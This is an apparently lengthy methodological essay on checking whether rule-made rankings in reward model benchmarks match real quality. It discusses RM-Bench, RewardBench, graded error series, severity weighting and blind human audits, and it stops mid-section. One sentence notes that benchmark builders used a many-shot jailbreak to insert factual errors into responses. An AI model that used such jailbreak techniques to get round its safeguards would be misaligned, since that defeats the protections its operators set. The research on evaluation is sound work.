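# Checking Whether Rule-Made Orderings in Reward Model Benchmarks Are Valid

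## Reward model benchmarks and labels made by rule

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, for how good the response is. Most reward models are language models with a changed final layer. Developers use them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model is not adjusted. It writes N responses to one prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In both cases, the reward model's errors affect the responses users get. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the post in which the Allen Institute for AI announced the first leaderboard for reward models, gives much the same reason for evaluating them.

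Researchers evaluate a reward model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts, each with one response labelled better (the chosen response) and at least one labelled worse (the rejected response). Many of these labels come from a rule rather than from anyone comparing the responses. Under such a rule, a response with errors added counts as worse than the original, and one with more errors counts as worse still. Checking whether such an ordering holds is a measurement problem, and psychology and educational testing had tools for such problems decades before reward models existed.

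### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Reward models learn from comparisons. In the usual recipe, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe, people see a prompt with two responses and pick one. Training then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

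Only the gap between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

Benchmarks keep the pairs and drop the probability. A pair counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher reward, and the score is the share of wins, or pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which R(prompt, chosen) > R(prompt, rejected)) / (all pairs)

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real rewards. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat that named quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. If the benchmark pairs the correct answer with the short false one, the model ranks them correctly by only 0.01, but this counts as much as a correct ranking by any other margin.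 If the benchmark pairs the correct answer with the long false one, the model ranks them incorrectly. Its accuracy on the two pairs is 50%, the same as expected from random scoring.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the chosen one must outscore all three, so random scoring gets 25%. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar format alongside ordinary pairs, and its results show how much stricter that format is. GPT-4o, used as a reward model, picked the chosen response in 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but ranked it above every other response in only 63.9% of the helpfulness lists.

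Developers rely on these percentages because it costs too much to test a reward model directly, by training a language model with it and seeing whether people like the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained the same language model separately with each of nine reward models, using 8,000 prompts and 16 sampled responses per prompt. They put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, and gathered 12,190 votes over six days. They stopped at nine because of the expense. RewardBench, the benchmark of Lambert and colleagues, requires scoring 5,970 responses and no training. Frick and colleagues picked their nine candidates partly for their high RewardBench scores, so a benchmark can determine which reward models get the expensive test.

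### Judged labels and constructed labels

One way to decide which response in a pair is labeled as chosen is to have a judge, meaning a person or model, compare or rate the responses. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every response on a five-point scale and formed pairs from responses with different ratings. In a sample of these pairs, human annotators agreed with the GPT-4 label on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. The judge may be wrong, but the label is based on an assessment of the responses in that pair.

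The alternative is a constructed label, where the rule that produces the responses also determines the label. The simplest rule damages a good response. For the chat part of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a prompt, then used a many-shot jailbreak (a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour) to put factual errors into the answer. The original becomes the chosen response and the damaged copy the rejected one, as in the example of superposition and entanglement. For math, they instead sampled several GPT-4o answers to the same problem and paired one whose result matched the reference with one whose result didn't.

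In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built part of their benchmark, LLMBar, by searching for an instruction similar to the original but distinct from it. They used a polished answer to that second instruction as the rejected response, which should read well but fail to follow the original instruction. Another rule relies on the reputation of models. In the easiest chat subset of RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues took the chosen responses from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Where a program can check a requirement, its results can determine the labels. Malik and colleagues add constraints to prompts, such as avoiding the letter u in the answer, run a verifier over the responses, and combine one that passes with three that fail.

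Most of these benchmarks add some human inspection, though its depth varies. Liu and colleagues had annotators confirm for each chat prompt that the errors had been inserted. Malik and colleagues verified the method for the off-topic responses in RewardBench 2, but not every item.

Rules are attractive because they cost less than annotators. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small open-source tool for testing judges, turned ten reference responses per language into 100 labelled pairs without an annotator, by applying five kinds of damage at two strengths. The same script would turn ten thousand responses into a hundred thousand pairs.

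Rules can also control how the two responses in a pair differ. If one response is a copy of the other with a changed fact, a reward model can't choose correctly just by recognising a particular model's style. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench around this idea. They criticise the practice of pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, which they say saves money but gives up this control.

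The most serious argument for labelling by rule is that the labels don't depend on raters' taste. Zeng and colleagues report that human annotators agreed on only 66% and 63% of pairs in two earlier preference sets, where chance would give 50%. Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%. On LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, agreement between experts rose to 94%. But Zeng and colleagues also examined every pair by hand and edited or discarded the bad ones, so the 94% doesn't show how reliable labels made by rule would be without inspection.

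Frick and colleagues object that artificial errors don't look like the errors a reward model encounters in training. For the part of their benchmark that tests correctness, they collected answers from four language models and used automatic checks to sort them, so the labels are still made by rule but the errors are natural.

### The restated task

A rule determines how a response is produced, which usually matches its quality well enough that mismatches are easy to overlook. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), an audit of seven benchmarks, reports a clear mismatch in RM-Bench. The prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. The chosen response is a single sentence that begins "Implement a Python program to find common elements in two sorted arrays" and mentions a two-pointer technique. It contains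 no code and restates the task with the added assumption that the arrays are sorted.

The rejected response describes the steps and then gives a working Python function that loops over both arrays and collects the matches. A strict reader could object that the list of matches is an extra data structure, but only the rejected response provides a program.

To test whether length and formatting sway reward models, Liu and colleagues made three variants of every response in their benchmark: detailed with Markdown formatting, detailed in plain text, and concise. GPT-4o wrote the concise variant by summarising the detailed one. A summary of a factual answer still answers the question, but summarising a program replaces the code with a description of it. The benchmark then compares responses across variants, including concise chosen responses against detailed rejected ones, and keeps the label from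 the original pair. When the chosen response is only a description and the rejected one contains working code, a reward model that scores the code higher loses the point. This is a reversed label, meaning one that marks the worse response as the better one.

Other rules can also produce invalid orderings. Zeng and colleagues saw that an answer to a neighbouring prompt might also answer the original, so they filtered out such cases by hand. Land and Bikel found one that remained, in which a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen response offers generalities, such as using a smooth surface. The rejected response, whose actual prompt was probably about warping, recommends glue stick, a hotter bed and several other fixes that suit the original question just as well. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, warns of a similar problem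 with automatic verifiers, since a response may be labelled "incorrect" only because of its format. Land and Bikel flag under 1% of items in some subsets and about a third in one.

KC states that the constructed label is valid "provided the perturbation strictly degrades quality". KC chose its perturbations to meet this condition, but applying them can't show that they do. For example, one perturbation cuts the last sentences of a response. This makes the response worse if those sentences held the conclusion, but may well improve it if they held a stock disclaimer, in which case the label is reversed.

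### Graded series

A rule can damage a response to different degrees, so it can produce more than a pair. A graded series consists of one original response and several altered versions of it, ordered by how much they were altered. A version's place in the series is its level, and level 0 is the original. For example, a series might start with a correct answer that contains at least four factual statements. Level 1 makes one of them false, level 2 makes that one and a second false, and so on up to level 4, which has four false statements. The rule ranks level 0 first and level 4 last. Any two versions form a pair with a constructed label, so the five texts give ten pairs.

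A series of altered versions can be in the wrong order even when the original is better than each of them. Suppose the third false statement flatly contradicts the second. A reader notices that something is off, so level 3 may mislead less than level 2 although it contains more errors. A benchmark that only pairs originals with altered versions would not reveal this problem, because the original still wins every comparison.

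Existing tools come close to this design. KC's tool applies two strengths of damage, which gives three levels including the original. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) generates a response for each score on an ordinal scale, such as the 1-to-6 scale for student essays. A second model rates the result, and the generator tries again if the rating misses the target.

*GAUGE* (2026) applies the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. It runs a single model under 12 configurations whose quality its designers fixed in advance, for example by capping the number of steps so low that the agent never reaches the decisive action. Task success, measured by a program that uses no language model, averaged 0.05 for the degraded configurations and 0.65 for the good and medium ones combined. This is good evidence that the degraded agents belong at the bottom, but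 the combined average can't show whether the good ones beat the medium ones.

### Ordinal validity

Ordinal validity is the degree to which the constructed order matches the order of quality that users take it to represent. For a set of pairs, a natural measure is the share in which the response labeled better is in fact better. A graded series can be measured the same way, by comparing every pair of levels. If levels 2 and 3 are swapped and everything else is right, nine of the ten pairs agree. The result depends on what "quality" means. The label on the array item may be correct about which text has an injected error, but it is reversed if quality means helping the person who asked.

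Reliability, by contrast, is consistency under repetition. Dev and colleagues test it by sending a judge exact duplicates of an item and comparing the scores. KC swaps the order in which the judge sees the two responses, and a small Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders on only 48% of Swahili items. A rule passes any such test perfectly because it gives the same label every time, even when that label is reversed, as it is on the array item.

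Whether a benchmark predicts training results is a separate question too. Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with their performance in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was much weaker with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some top scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model than the one being trained. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77% between their own benchmark and the votes on the trained models, and a negative correlation for RewardBench among top reward models.

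All these correlations compare whole reward models, so they are weak evidence of whether individual labels are right. A few hundred reversed labels could lower every model's score by a similar amount, which would barely change the ranking or the correlation. A mismatch between base models, however, would make the benchmark's predictions unreliable even if every label were right.

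## Stating what a constructed ordering claims

The claim that more errors make a response worse is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which responses to compare or what result would count against it. Suppose a careful reader finds levels 2 and 3 equally good in the graded series with one to four false statements. This refutes the claim that every added error makes the answer worse, but not the claim that added errors never improve the answer, or the claim that answers get worse on average. An auditor has to choose among these claims before collecting data, because afterwards they could switch to whichever claim the data didn't refute.

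### Strict orders, weak orders and ties

In a strict order, each level is worse than the one before it. In a weak order, each level is no better than the one before it, so neighbouring levels may tie. With q(k) for the quality of level k:

strict: q(0) > q(1) > q(2) > q(3) > q(4)

weak: q(0) ≥ q(1) ≥ q(2) ≥ q(3) ≥ q(4)

The weak form is easier to defend, because a reader who has given up on a response after four misspelled names probably doesn't care about a fifth. But pairwise accuracy relies on the strict form, because when two responses are equally good, neither ranking is correct. If 10% of a benchmark's pairs were ties and all its other labels were right, a perfect reward model that ranked the tied pairs at random would score about 95%.

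Some rules are designed to produce pairs that should tie. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, evaluate document parsers, which are programs that turn pages into text and tables. To check that their scoring reacts sensibly, they make one change to a correct output and measure how far the score falls. Of their 330 kinds of change, 90 are benign variations, such as writing the same table in HTML instead of Markdown, which should not lower the score. In practice they accept any drop below 0.5 points out of 100. Anyone who claims equality has to set a tolerance like this, because two measured scores are rarely identical.

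### Nested errors and counted errors

A total order ranks every pair of responses, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. How a rule adds errors determines which kind of order it can support.

Errors are nested when response b contains all the errors of response a plus at least one more. If E(a) and E(b) are the sets of errors in the two responses, E(a) is a proper subset of E(b). We can then rank a above b by assuming only that adding an error to a response makes it worse, without deciding how bad any particular error is.

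Counting errors gives the right order in general only under a much stronger assumption: any two errors must together be worse than any single error, any three must be worse than any two, and so on. But if one answer gives a dangerous dose of a medicine and another misspells two names, most people would rather receive the second, even though it has more errors.

Four possible errors can be present or absent in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which form 120 pairs. Of these, 65 can be ranked by nesting and 93 by counting. The 28 pairs that only counting ranks are ones like "error A" against "errors B and C", where the order depends entirely on how severe the errors are. The remaining 27 pairs have equal counts.

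A series that keeps its earlier errors and adds one at each level avoids the 28 doubtful pairs. It uses five of the 16 combinations, and all ten of its pairs are nested. If the script instead draws fresh errors for every level, so that level 2 has two errors but not the one from level 1, only the comparisons with the original are nested. Both series fit the description "one to four injected errors", so an auditor has to read the script or compare the texts to tell them apart.

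### How T2IScoreScore avoids doubtful comparisons

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces T2IScoreScore, a benchmark built around this distinction. It tests metrics that rate how faithfully a generated image follows its prompt. It contains 165 semantic error graphs, each with one prompt and 4 to 76 images sorted into nodes. The images in the top node have no errors. Each step down adds a specific error, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, and a node's error count is the number of steps on the shortest path back to the top.

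The team made the graphs in three ways. For some, they removed details from a prompt one by one and generated images for each reduced prompt. For others, they arranged stock photographs by their differences and then wrote a prompt to fit the photographs at the top. For the rest, they ran an image generator many times on one prompt and annotated the errors. Three annotators checked each graph.

One prompt is for an image of a boy in a green shirt posing with some fruit. In one node the fruit is missing, and in another the shirt is blue. Each node has one error, and Saxon and colleagues regard the choice between them as subjective. A node below these two has both errors, so its images are worse than those in either parent node, regardless of which error a viewer thinks is more serious.

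The scoring follows this structure by splitting each graph into walks, which are paths from the top node down through accumulating errors. It computes Spearman's rank correlation between the images' error counts and the metric's scores on each walk, then averages the correlations across walks. Nodes with one error each never share a walk, so their ranking relative to each other does not affect the result.

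In another graph, the prompt is "The beach is crowded with red and white umbrellas". One node contains images of empty beaches without umbrellas, and another contains images of umbrellas standing in water with no beach. Each node has one error, but every metric tested gave lower scores to the images without a beach. The metrics may be right, since the beach is the subject of the sentence, or they may share a bias, and error counts can't show which. If the benchmark had scored all pairs by error count, it would have treated the two nodes as tied and penalized every metric for scoring them differently.

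Ties still affect the correlation within a walk, because most nodes hold several images. Saxon and colleagues give the example of four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. A metric that scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets a perfect correlation. A metric that scores them 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 also puts every less faulty image above every more faulty one, but its correlation is about 0.95 in size when tied ranks are averaged, as is usual. Using this statistic assumes that images with the same number of errors are equally faithful, which nobody meant to claim. This puts metrics with continuous scores at a disadvantage, because they rarely produce ties. A test of the intended claim would leave out pairs with equal error counts.

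T2IScoreScore's nesting is also less strict than text would allow. The images in a lower node are different pictures rather than edited copies of the ones above, so they may differ in ways that no annotator listed. With text, a script can copy a response and change one fact while keeping everything else fixed.

### Where nesting breaks down

When a script makes several edits in a row, the errors don't always accumulate, because a later edit can remove an error that an earlier one introduced. Suppose a script changes a date to a false one and then deletes the paragraph containing it. It has made two edits, but the resulting text has only one error, the missing paragraph. Whether that is worse than a false date in an otherwise complete answer is again a question of severity. An auditor should therefore list the errors in each finished text, not the edits in the script.

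Errors can also interact. For example, two false statements may openly contradict each other, or a second sign error in a calculation may cancel the first and restore the correct result. In such cases the assumption that an added error makes a response worse is false, and ranking errors by severity would not fix it. Auditors can find these failures more easily than failures of counting because they need to look at only one added error at a time.

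### Count and severity

Edits of the same kind can do very different amounts of harm. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) includes three examples of a deleted phrase in its training for annotators who rate simplified sentences. Removing "Like so many hyped books before it" from an opinion about a novel is rated a minor loss. Removing "on 29 January 2018" from a sentence about two security flaws is rated one step higher, because the reader no longer learns when they became public. Removing the clause that names glycolysis is rated major, because the "it" in the rest of the sentence then refers to nothing. A rule that counts deletions would put all three at level 1.

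Counting characters doesn't solve this. A common measure of parsing quality, 1-NED, takes the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the correct text, divides it by length, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a page of 1,000 characters includes a sidebar of 100. An output that leaves out the sidebar needs 100 edits and scores 0.9. An output that puts the sidebar in the wrong place can need 200 edits, because each moved character must be deleted in one place and inserted in another. That output would score only 0.8, even though a reader can still find the sidebar.

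Doulcet and colleagues assign each kind of error a severity. Dropped paragraphs and flipped negations are critical, even though a flipped negation may change only one word. Moved blocks are major, and scattered typos are minor. A critical error must lower the score by at least 10 points, a major one by at least 5, and a minor one by 1 to 25. Because these ranges overlap, the policy doesn't guarantee that worse errors lower the score more. A scoring method could take off 20 points for typos and 10 for a flipped negation and still meet every target.

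They are also open about where the classes come from, calling the policy "expert judgment, not a measurement". The team works at LlamaIndex, which sells one of the parsers in the comparison. In a side experiment, they gave a language model a page and two faulty outputs and asked which was better. The model chose the output with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. They take this as a weakness of the model, which may be right, but the disagreement alone can't show whether the model or the severity class was wrong. The same model usually chose a correct output over a faulty one, a nested comparison that needs no severity classes.

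*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), a paper on machine translation, used translations in which professional annotators had marked every error. The penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for text that doesn't translate the source at all. On this scale, a translation with one major error is worse than one with two, three or four minor errors, so ranking by error count instead of severity would get all three comparisons wrong.

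In their English-to-German data, annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors with an average weight of 0.139, for a total of about 262 points. They marked only 39 non-translations, but these totaled 975 points. They also recorded 770 creative reinterpretations, which they gave no weight.

DiIanni and Deutsch then asked how an evaluation based on rankings deals with this. They imagined a separate metric for each of the 23 error categories, each detecting only that kind of error, and detecting it perfectly. They ranked these metrics by how often each one ordered two translations of the same text as the human scores did, with credit for correctly predicted ties. The punctuation metric came third and the non-translation metric tied for sixteenth. When they instead used a correlation based on the size of the differences, the non-translation metric rose to second and the punctuation metric fell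 to fifteenth. Across all categories, the ranking-based results correlated at 0.66 with error counts and 0.30 with average weights, while the results based on the size of the differences correlated at 0.40 and 0.74.

Pairwise accuracy for reward models is also based on rankings, so a pair that differs by a comma counts as much as a pair that differs by a dangerous dose. If the rule produces mostly small errors, the benchmark can mostly measure sensitivity to small errors, even if all its labels are right.

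### Worse by which standard

T2IScoreScore claims to order images by only one criterion, faithfulness to the prompt, so an image with the wrong shirt colour may be more beautiful than the one above it without making the order wrong. Reward model benchmarks usually inject one kind of error too, but people tend to read their scores as a measure of general quality. To conclude that a less accurate response is worse overall, an auditor must also assume that the change in accuracy outweighs everything else that changed. This assumption is fairly safe when the response is otherwise an exact copy, but much less safe when a language model rewrites the whole response to insert the error, because the rewrite may also be shorter, clearer or better organised.

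Sometimes people disagree about whether a change is an error. If a parser leaves out a page's running header and footer, ParseBench-2's scoring counts this as lost content, olmOCR-Bench requires it, and OmniDocBench ignores it. Each approach makes sense for some use of the text. Doulcet and colleagues list this change among 24 debatable ones, which they publish but exclude from their tests. A reward model benchmark could do the same with changes whose effect depends on what the user wants.

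### Every case or the average case

An ordering can hold on average but still be wrong for many individual pairs. Suppose the altered response is one point worse than the original on some quality scale in 80 of 100 pairs, and two points better in the other 20. Altered responses are then worse by an average of (80 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 0.4 points. But 20 of the 100 labels are reversed, so a perfect reward model would score only 80%.

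How strong the claim must be depends on how the benchmark uses the order. If the benchmark reports only the average reward at each level, an order that holds on average may be enough. Pairwise accuracy scores every label separately, so a perfect model is marked wrong on each reversed label. Most rules that work on natural text will produce some exceptions, so it is more useful to claim a rate, such as "at least 98% of these labels are right", which an auditor can test on a random sample. The claim should also give a separate rate for each kind of alteration, because a high overall rate can hide one kind that usually produces wrong labels.

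The same alteration can be more severe in one case than in another. When a parser replaces the names in a chart's legend with "Series 1" and "Series 2", Doulcet and colleagues call this critical if the chart has several series and major if it has only one. A rule that assigns levels by kind of alteration would give both cases the same level.

### Within one prompt or across prompts

"Level 2 is worse than level 1" usually refers to two answers to the same prompt. A stronger claim is that any level 2 response is worse than any level 1 response, even across prompts. Nesting doesn't support the stronger claim, because answers to different prompts don't share their errors. Two wrong dates in a long history of Venice may matter less than one wrong temperature in a chicken recipe.

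Rewards are also poorly suited to comparing responses to different prompts. Only the gap between two rewards determines the predicted preference, so adding 3 to every reward for one prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. Training on pairs therefore gives no reason to expect a reward of 2 to mean the same for two different prompts.

DiIanni and Deutsch show what can happen when an evaluation mixes the two kinds of comparison. One metric in their data uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score and cannot rank them. It still came 13th out of 26 metrics when they computed one correlation over all translations of all texts, presumably because some texts are harder to translate and it had learned to detect them. A reward model that detected difficult prompts could do well in the same way if a benchmark pooled levels across prompts.

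### Claims that a change leaves the ranking intact

Some benchmarks alter responses in ways that are meant to change nothing relevant. If a reward model's preference then changes, this reveals a weakness, provided that the claim that nothing relevant changed is true. That claim needs the same scrutiny as a claim that a response got worse.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to prompts and responses from RewardBench. They saw that even a trivial change might affect quality. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning, but a reader could fairly find it uglier and rate it lower. So they claim only that the ranking stays the same, reasoning that a change made to both responses affects both equally.

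If the chosen response is better by g points, and the change lowers the chosen response's quality by c points and the rejected one's by r points, the ranking holds as long as c − r < g. This is always true when the damage is equal. But the same operation can damage the two responses unequally, which matters most when one is short and they were close in quality to begin with.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the ordering nearly fails. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, presumably losing because it names three. After a transformation that converts text to speech and back, the chosen response becomes "Dolphin in Shark." and "sharks" in the rejected one becomes "sharps". The rejected response now names exactly two real animals, whales and dolphins, while the chosen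 one no longer reads as a list of two animals. A switch in a reward model's preference would be defensible here.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their more natural transformations, such as paraphrases and typing errors, may not preserve meaning perfectly. They required a minimum similarity between old and new text for some of these and checked others by hand on a small scale. Their template-based and task-specific transformations are often safer. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a box and the rejected one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats can't make a wrong answer right, yet it lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, which is strong evidence that the reward model relied on the format. Wu and colleagues also found that the most accurate of seven reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.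 Those 28 include both safe and doubtful transformations, so this result is weaker evidence about which model is best.

Their main measure, the drop in accuracy, also differs from their original claim, which is that each ranking stays the same, whether or not the label is right. Accuracy compares rankings with labels, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and a transformation makes ten right rankings wrong and ten wrong ones right, its accuracy is still 80% even though 20 rankings have changed. Counting the changed rankings directly would avoid this problem and would also work on a benchmark with doubtful labels.

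Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, make the claim about averages. They start from a reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. A model is suitable for a given kind of alteration if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m:

average confidence on original pairs ≤ average confidence on altered pairs + m

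They test this and reject suitability only when the fall is both statistically significant and larger than the margin m, which users set themselves. The claim is unusually exact, and data could plainly refute it. However, the test lets rises in confidence on some pairs offset falls on others, and it never counts a rise in the average as a failure. One of their 26 reward models became clearly more confident when both responses got longer, which would worry anyone who wants rewards to ignore length.

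The premise that the ten alterations preserve quality is less secure than the test. Zang and colleagues first describe the alterations as "semantically equivalent but stylistically divergent", but later write that two of them, replacing words with synonyms and translating the response, "alter the semantic core of the response". Those two produced the most widespread failures. On the chat items, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. If these alterations change the meaning, some of the lost confidence may be justified, because a bad synonym or a mistranslation can narrow the gap between a good response and a poor one.

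Zang and colleagues trained language models with ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once on altered data. The altered data harmed the language models more when the reward model had a larger measured fall (a rank correlation of −0.88). But they had picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to inflate a correlation. The result also shows only that the falls matter for training on such data. An alteration that damages responses could produce the same result as one that leaves them equally good.

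### Three tables of evidence

Once an auditor has written down a claim, the evidence can be a response matrix, which is a table of ones and zeros. The rows and columns it needs depend on the question.

| Rows | Columns | A 1 means | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Levels of a graded series | The judge rated this level below the original | Does a judge who notices lesser damage also notice greater damage? |
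| Responses | Independent checks | The response passed the check | Do the levels match measured quality? |
| Reward models | Benchmark items | The model gave the chosen response the higher reward | Is this item's label reversed? |

In a table of judges by levels, each judge has a row such as 0 1 1 1, which means that the judge missed the damage at level 1 and noticed it from level 2 on. A row like 1 0 1 1 is odd if the errors are nested, because the error noticed at level 1 is still there at level 2. One such row may be a lapse of attention, but many at the same level suggest that the added error made the text look better. Guttman and Mokken scaling turn these patterns into statistics. Even if every row fits the expected pattern, the levels may be ordered by how easily people see the damage rather than by how much harm it does. For example, people notice a misspelled heading more easily than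 a wrong dose.

A table with a row for each response and a column for each check measures quality more directly. For a series of damaged programs, the columns could be ten test inputs. If levels 0 to 3 pass 10, 8, 8 and 3 tests, the results fit a weak order and refute a strict one, at least as far as these tests can distinguish the programs. The auditor can also compare levels test by test. If level 2 passes a test that level 1 fails, it is better on that test, even though the totals are equal. The checks must be independent of the rule that made the ordering. Confirming that a script inserted three false statements shows only that the script ran. If no program can test the responses, the columns can hold human ratings of the injected errors.

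A table of each reward model's scores on each benchmark item takes the least work, because developers have usually computed the scores already. It works on ordinary pairs, without a graded series. If an item's label is right, reward models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should get that item right more often than weak ones do. When the strong models fail it and the weak ones pass, the label may be reversed, and developers can use monotonicity tests and item response theory to search thousands of items for this pattern. Strong models may also fail an item because they share a bias, so someone still has to read the two responses before changing the label.

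## Checking the levels against independent judgment

An auditor can check damaged code automatically by running it and counting the tests it fails. For most other responses, the auditor has to ask people whether level 2 is worse than level 1. Psychologists make similar comparisons to check their questionnaires. A questionnaire gains support, called known-groups validity, if it separates groups already known to differ in what it measures.

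### Groups already known to differ

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how Thurstone and Chave tested a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who didn't go to church. The scores differed. This couldn't prove that the questionnaire worked, because it was meant to measure something subtler than attendance. But if the scores hadn't differed, there would have been good reason to doubt the questionnaire.

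Cronbach and Meehl expected scores on a test of attitudes toward the church to match church attendance only coarsely, because some people attend without enthusiasm. Too close a match is a warning sign. They would suspect an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, since it may measure little besides age. Similarly, a reward model that ranks every injected error correctly may have learned to recognise the style of the model that injected the errors.

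A reward model benchmark is a known-groups test. The reward model is the instrument, the chosen and rejected responses are the groups, and pairwise accuracy measures how well the instrument separates them. When church attendance defines the groups, researchers can look up who attends, but a rule establishes only which responses a script altered. If a reward model scores badly, then, either the model or the grouping may be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the instrument doesn't measure the intended quality, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. People who read a low benchmark score as a weakness of the reward model assume the first explanation without checking the other two.

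Sometimes the groups are based only on someone's opinion. In *A Known Group Analysis Validity Study of the Vanderbilt Assessment of Leadership* (2014), school superintendents named the principals they believed to be in the top and bottom 20% of their district. The assessment placed principals in the same group as the superintendents did about 70% of the time. The superintendents may have been wrong about some of the other 30%, but we can't tell how many from the percentage. Benchmarks that sort responses by the win rates of the models that wrote them have the same problem.

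*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) includes a known-groups test in which one of two scales gave the opposite of the expected result. A model scored therapists' replies from counselling sessions that experts had rated as high or low in quality. Its average score for attunement to the client was 1.56 in the good sessions and 0.49 in the poor ones, but its average score for persistence towards the session's goal was higher in the poor sessions (1.95) than in the good ones (1.66). The paper takes this as support for treating the two scales as distinct, because a confrontational therapist pushes hard for the goal and listens badly. That explanation is plausible, but Cronbach and Meehl ask for fresh data whenever someone changes a theory to fit a failed prediction. An auditor who merges or drops levels after seeing which ones failed also needs fresh data.

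An auditor can test the labels instead of the reward model by checking whether independent judges find a difference between the levels. This works only if the judges don't know the rule used to create the levels.

### Collecting blind comparisons

Before asking anyone to compare responses, the auditor should check that the alteration happened. A response may contain no dates for a date-changing script to alter, and a language model told to insert a false statement may insert a true one. The auditor should count these cases separately, because they show that the script needs fixing, whereas an error that is present but doesn't make the response worse is evidence against the rule.

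The auditor then draws a random sample of series for each kind of alteration and has people compare adjacent levels, because comparing each altered version only with the original can't show whether the altered versions are in the right order. A rater sees the prompt and two responses in random order and picks the response they would rather receive.

Clinical trials often hide from assessors which patients received the treatment, and *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) draws on this practice in its design for testing model judges. Raters auditing a graded series should not know which response has more errors, or that the responses have levels. They should also see only one pair from each series, because someone who sees several versions of a text can work out what the script does.

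Studies with other aims often break these conditions for good reasons. In *APEX* (2026), annotators rated how different a degraded image looked from the original. After each of three practice trials, they saw the true severity level, which helped them use the scale similarly. In an audit, showing raters the true levels would teach them the order they are supposed to test.

*Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (2025) screened its raters partly by how often they judged the more heavily compressed image to be more distorted. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers if the order is certain, but it is circular if the ratings are meant to test the order. For example, if raters guess on 20 pairs each and the auditor keeps only those who agree with the constructed order at least 12 times, about a quarter remain, and they will have agreed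 with the order 64% of the time on average. The image study also measured raters' consistency by asking about each pair in mirrored form, and auditors can safely screen on that.

Raters who don't know the rule still need to know enough about the subject to judge the responses. Neda Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, injected errors into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks and asked six language models whether each run was safe. Some errors, such as skipping a laboratory check, left the agent's final answer unchanged. When the models saw only that answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and flagged faulty runs no more often. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it had received, they flagged faulty runs up to 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. A human rater who doesn't know the right dose of a drug similarly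 lacks the information needed to spot a wrong one. The auditor can give raters reference material, or recruit experts, without telling them which response the script changed.

The test must also either allow ties or force raters to choose. If 100 raters compare levels 3 and 4 and have to choose, 52 might prefer level 3. With ties allowed, 30 might prefer level 3, 26 prefer level 4 and 44 see no difference, or the split might be 52 to 48 with no ties. In the second case, the added error matters to people, but it makes some responses better and others worse. Forced choices give the same result in both cases. However, they prevent raters from using "tie" to avoid a difficult comparison, so they suit a test of the strict order, while a test of the weak order needs ties.

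### From a trend to single steps

Suppose an audit tests graded series with five levels. For each step between adjacent levels, 100 raters make one forced choice each, each about a different series.

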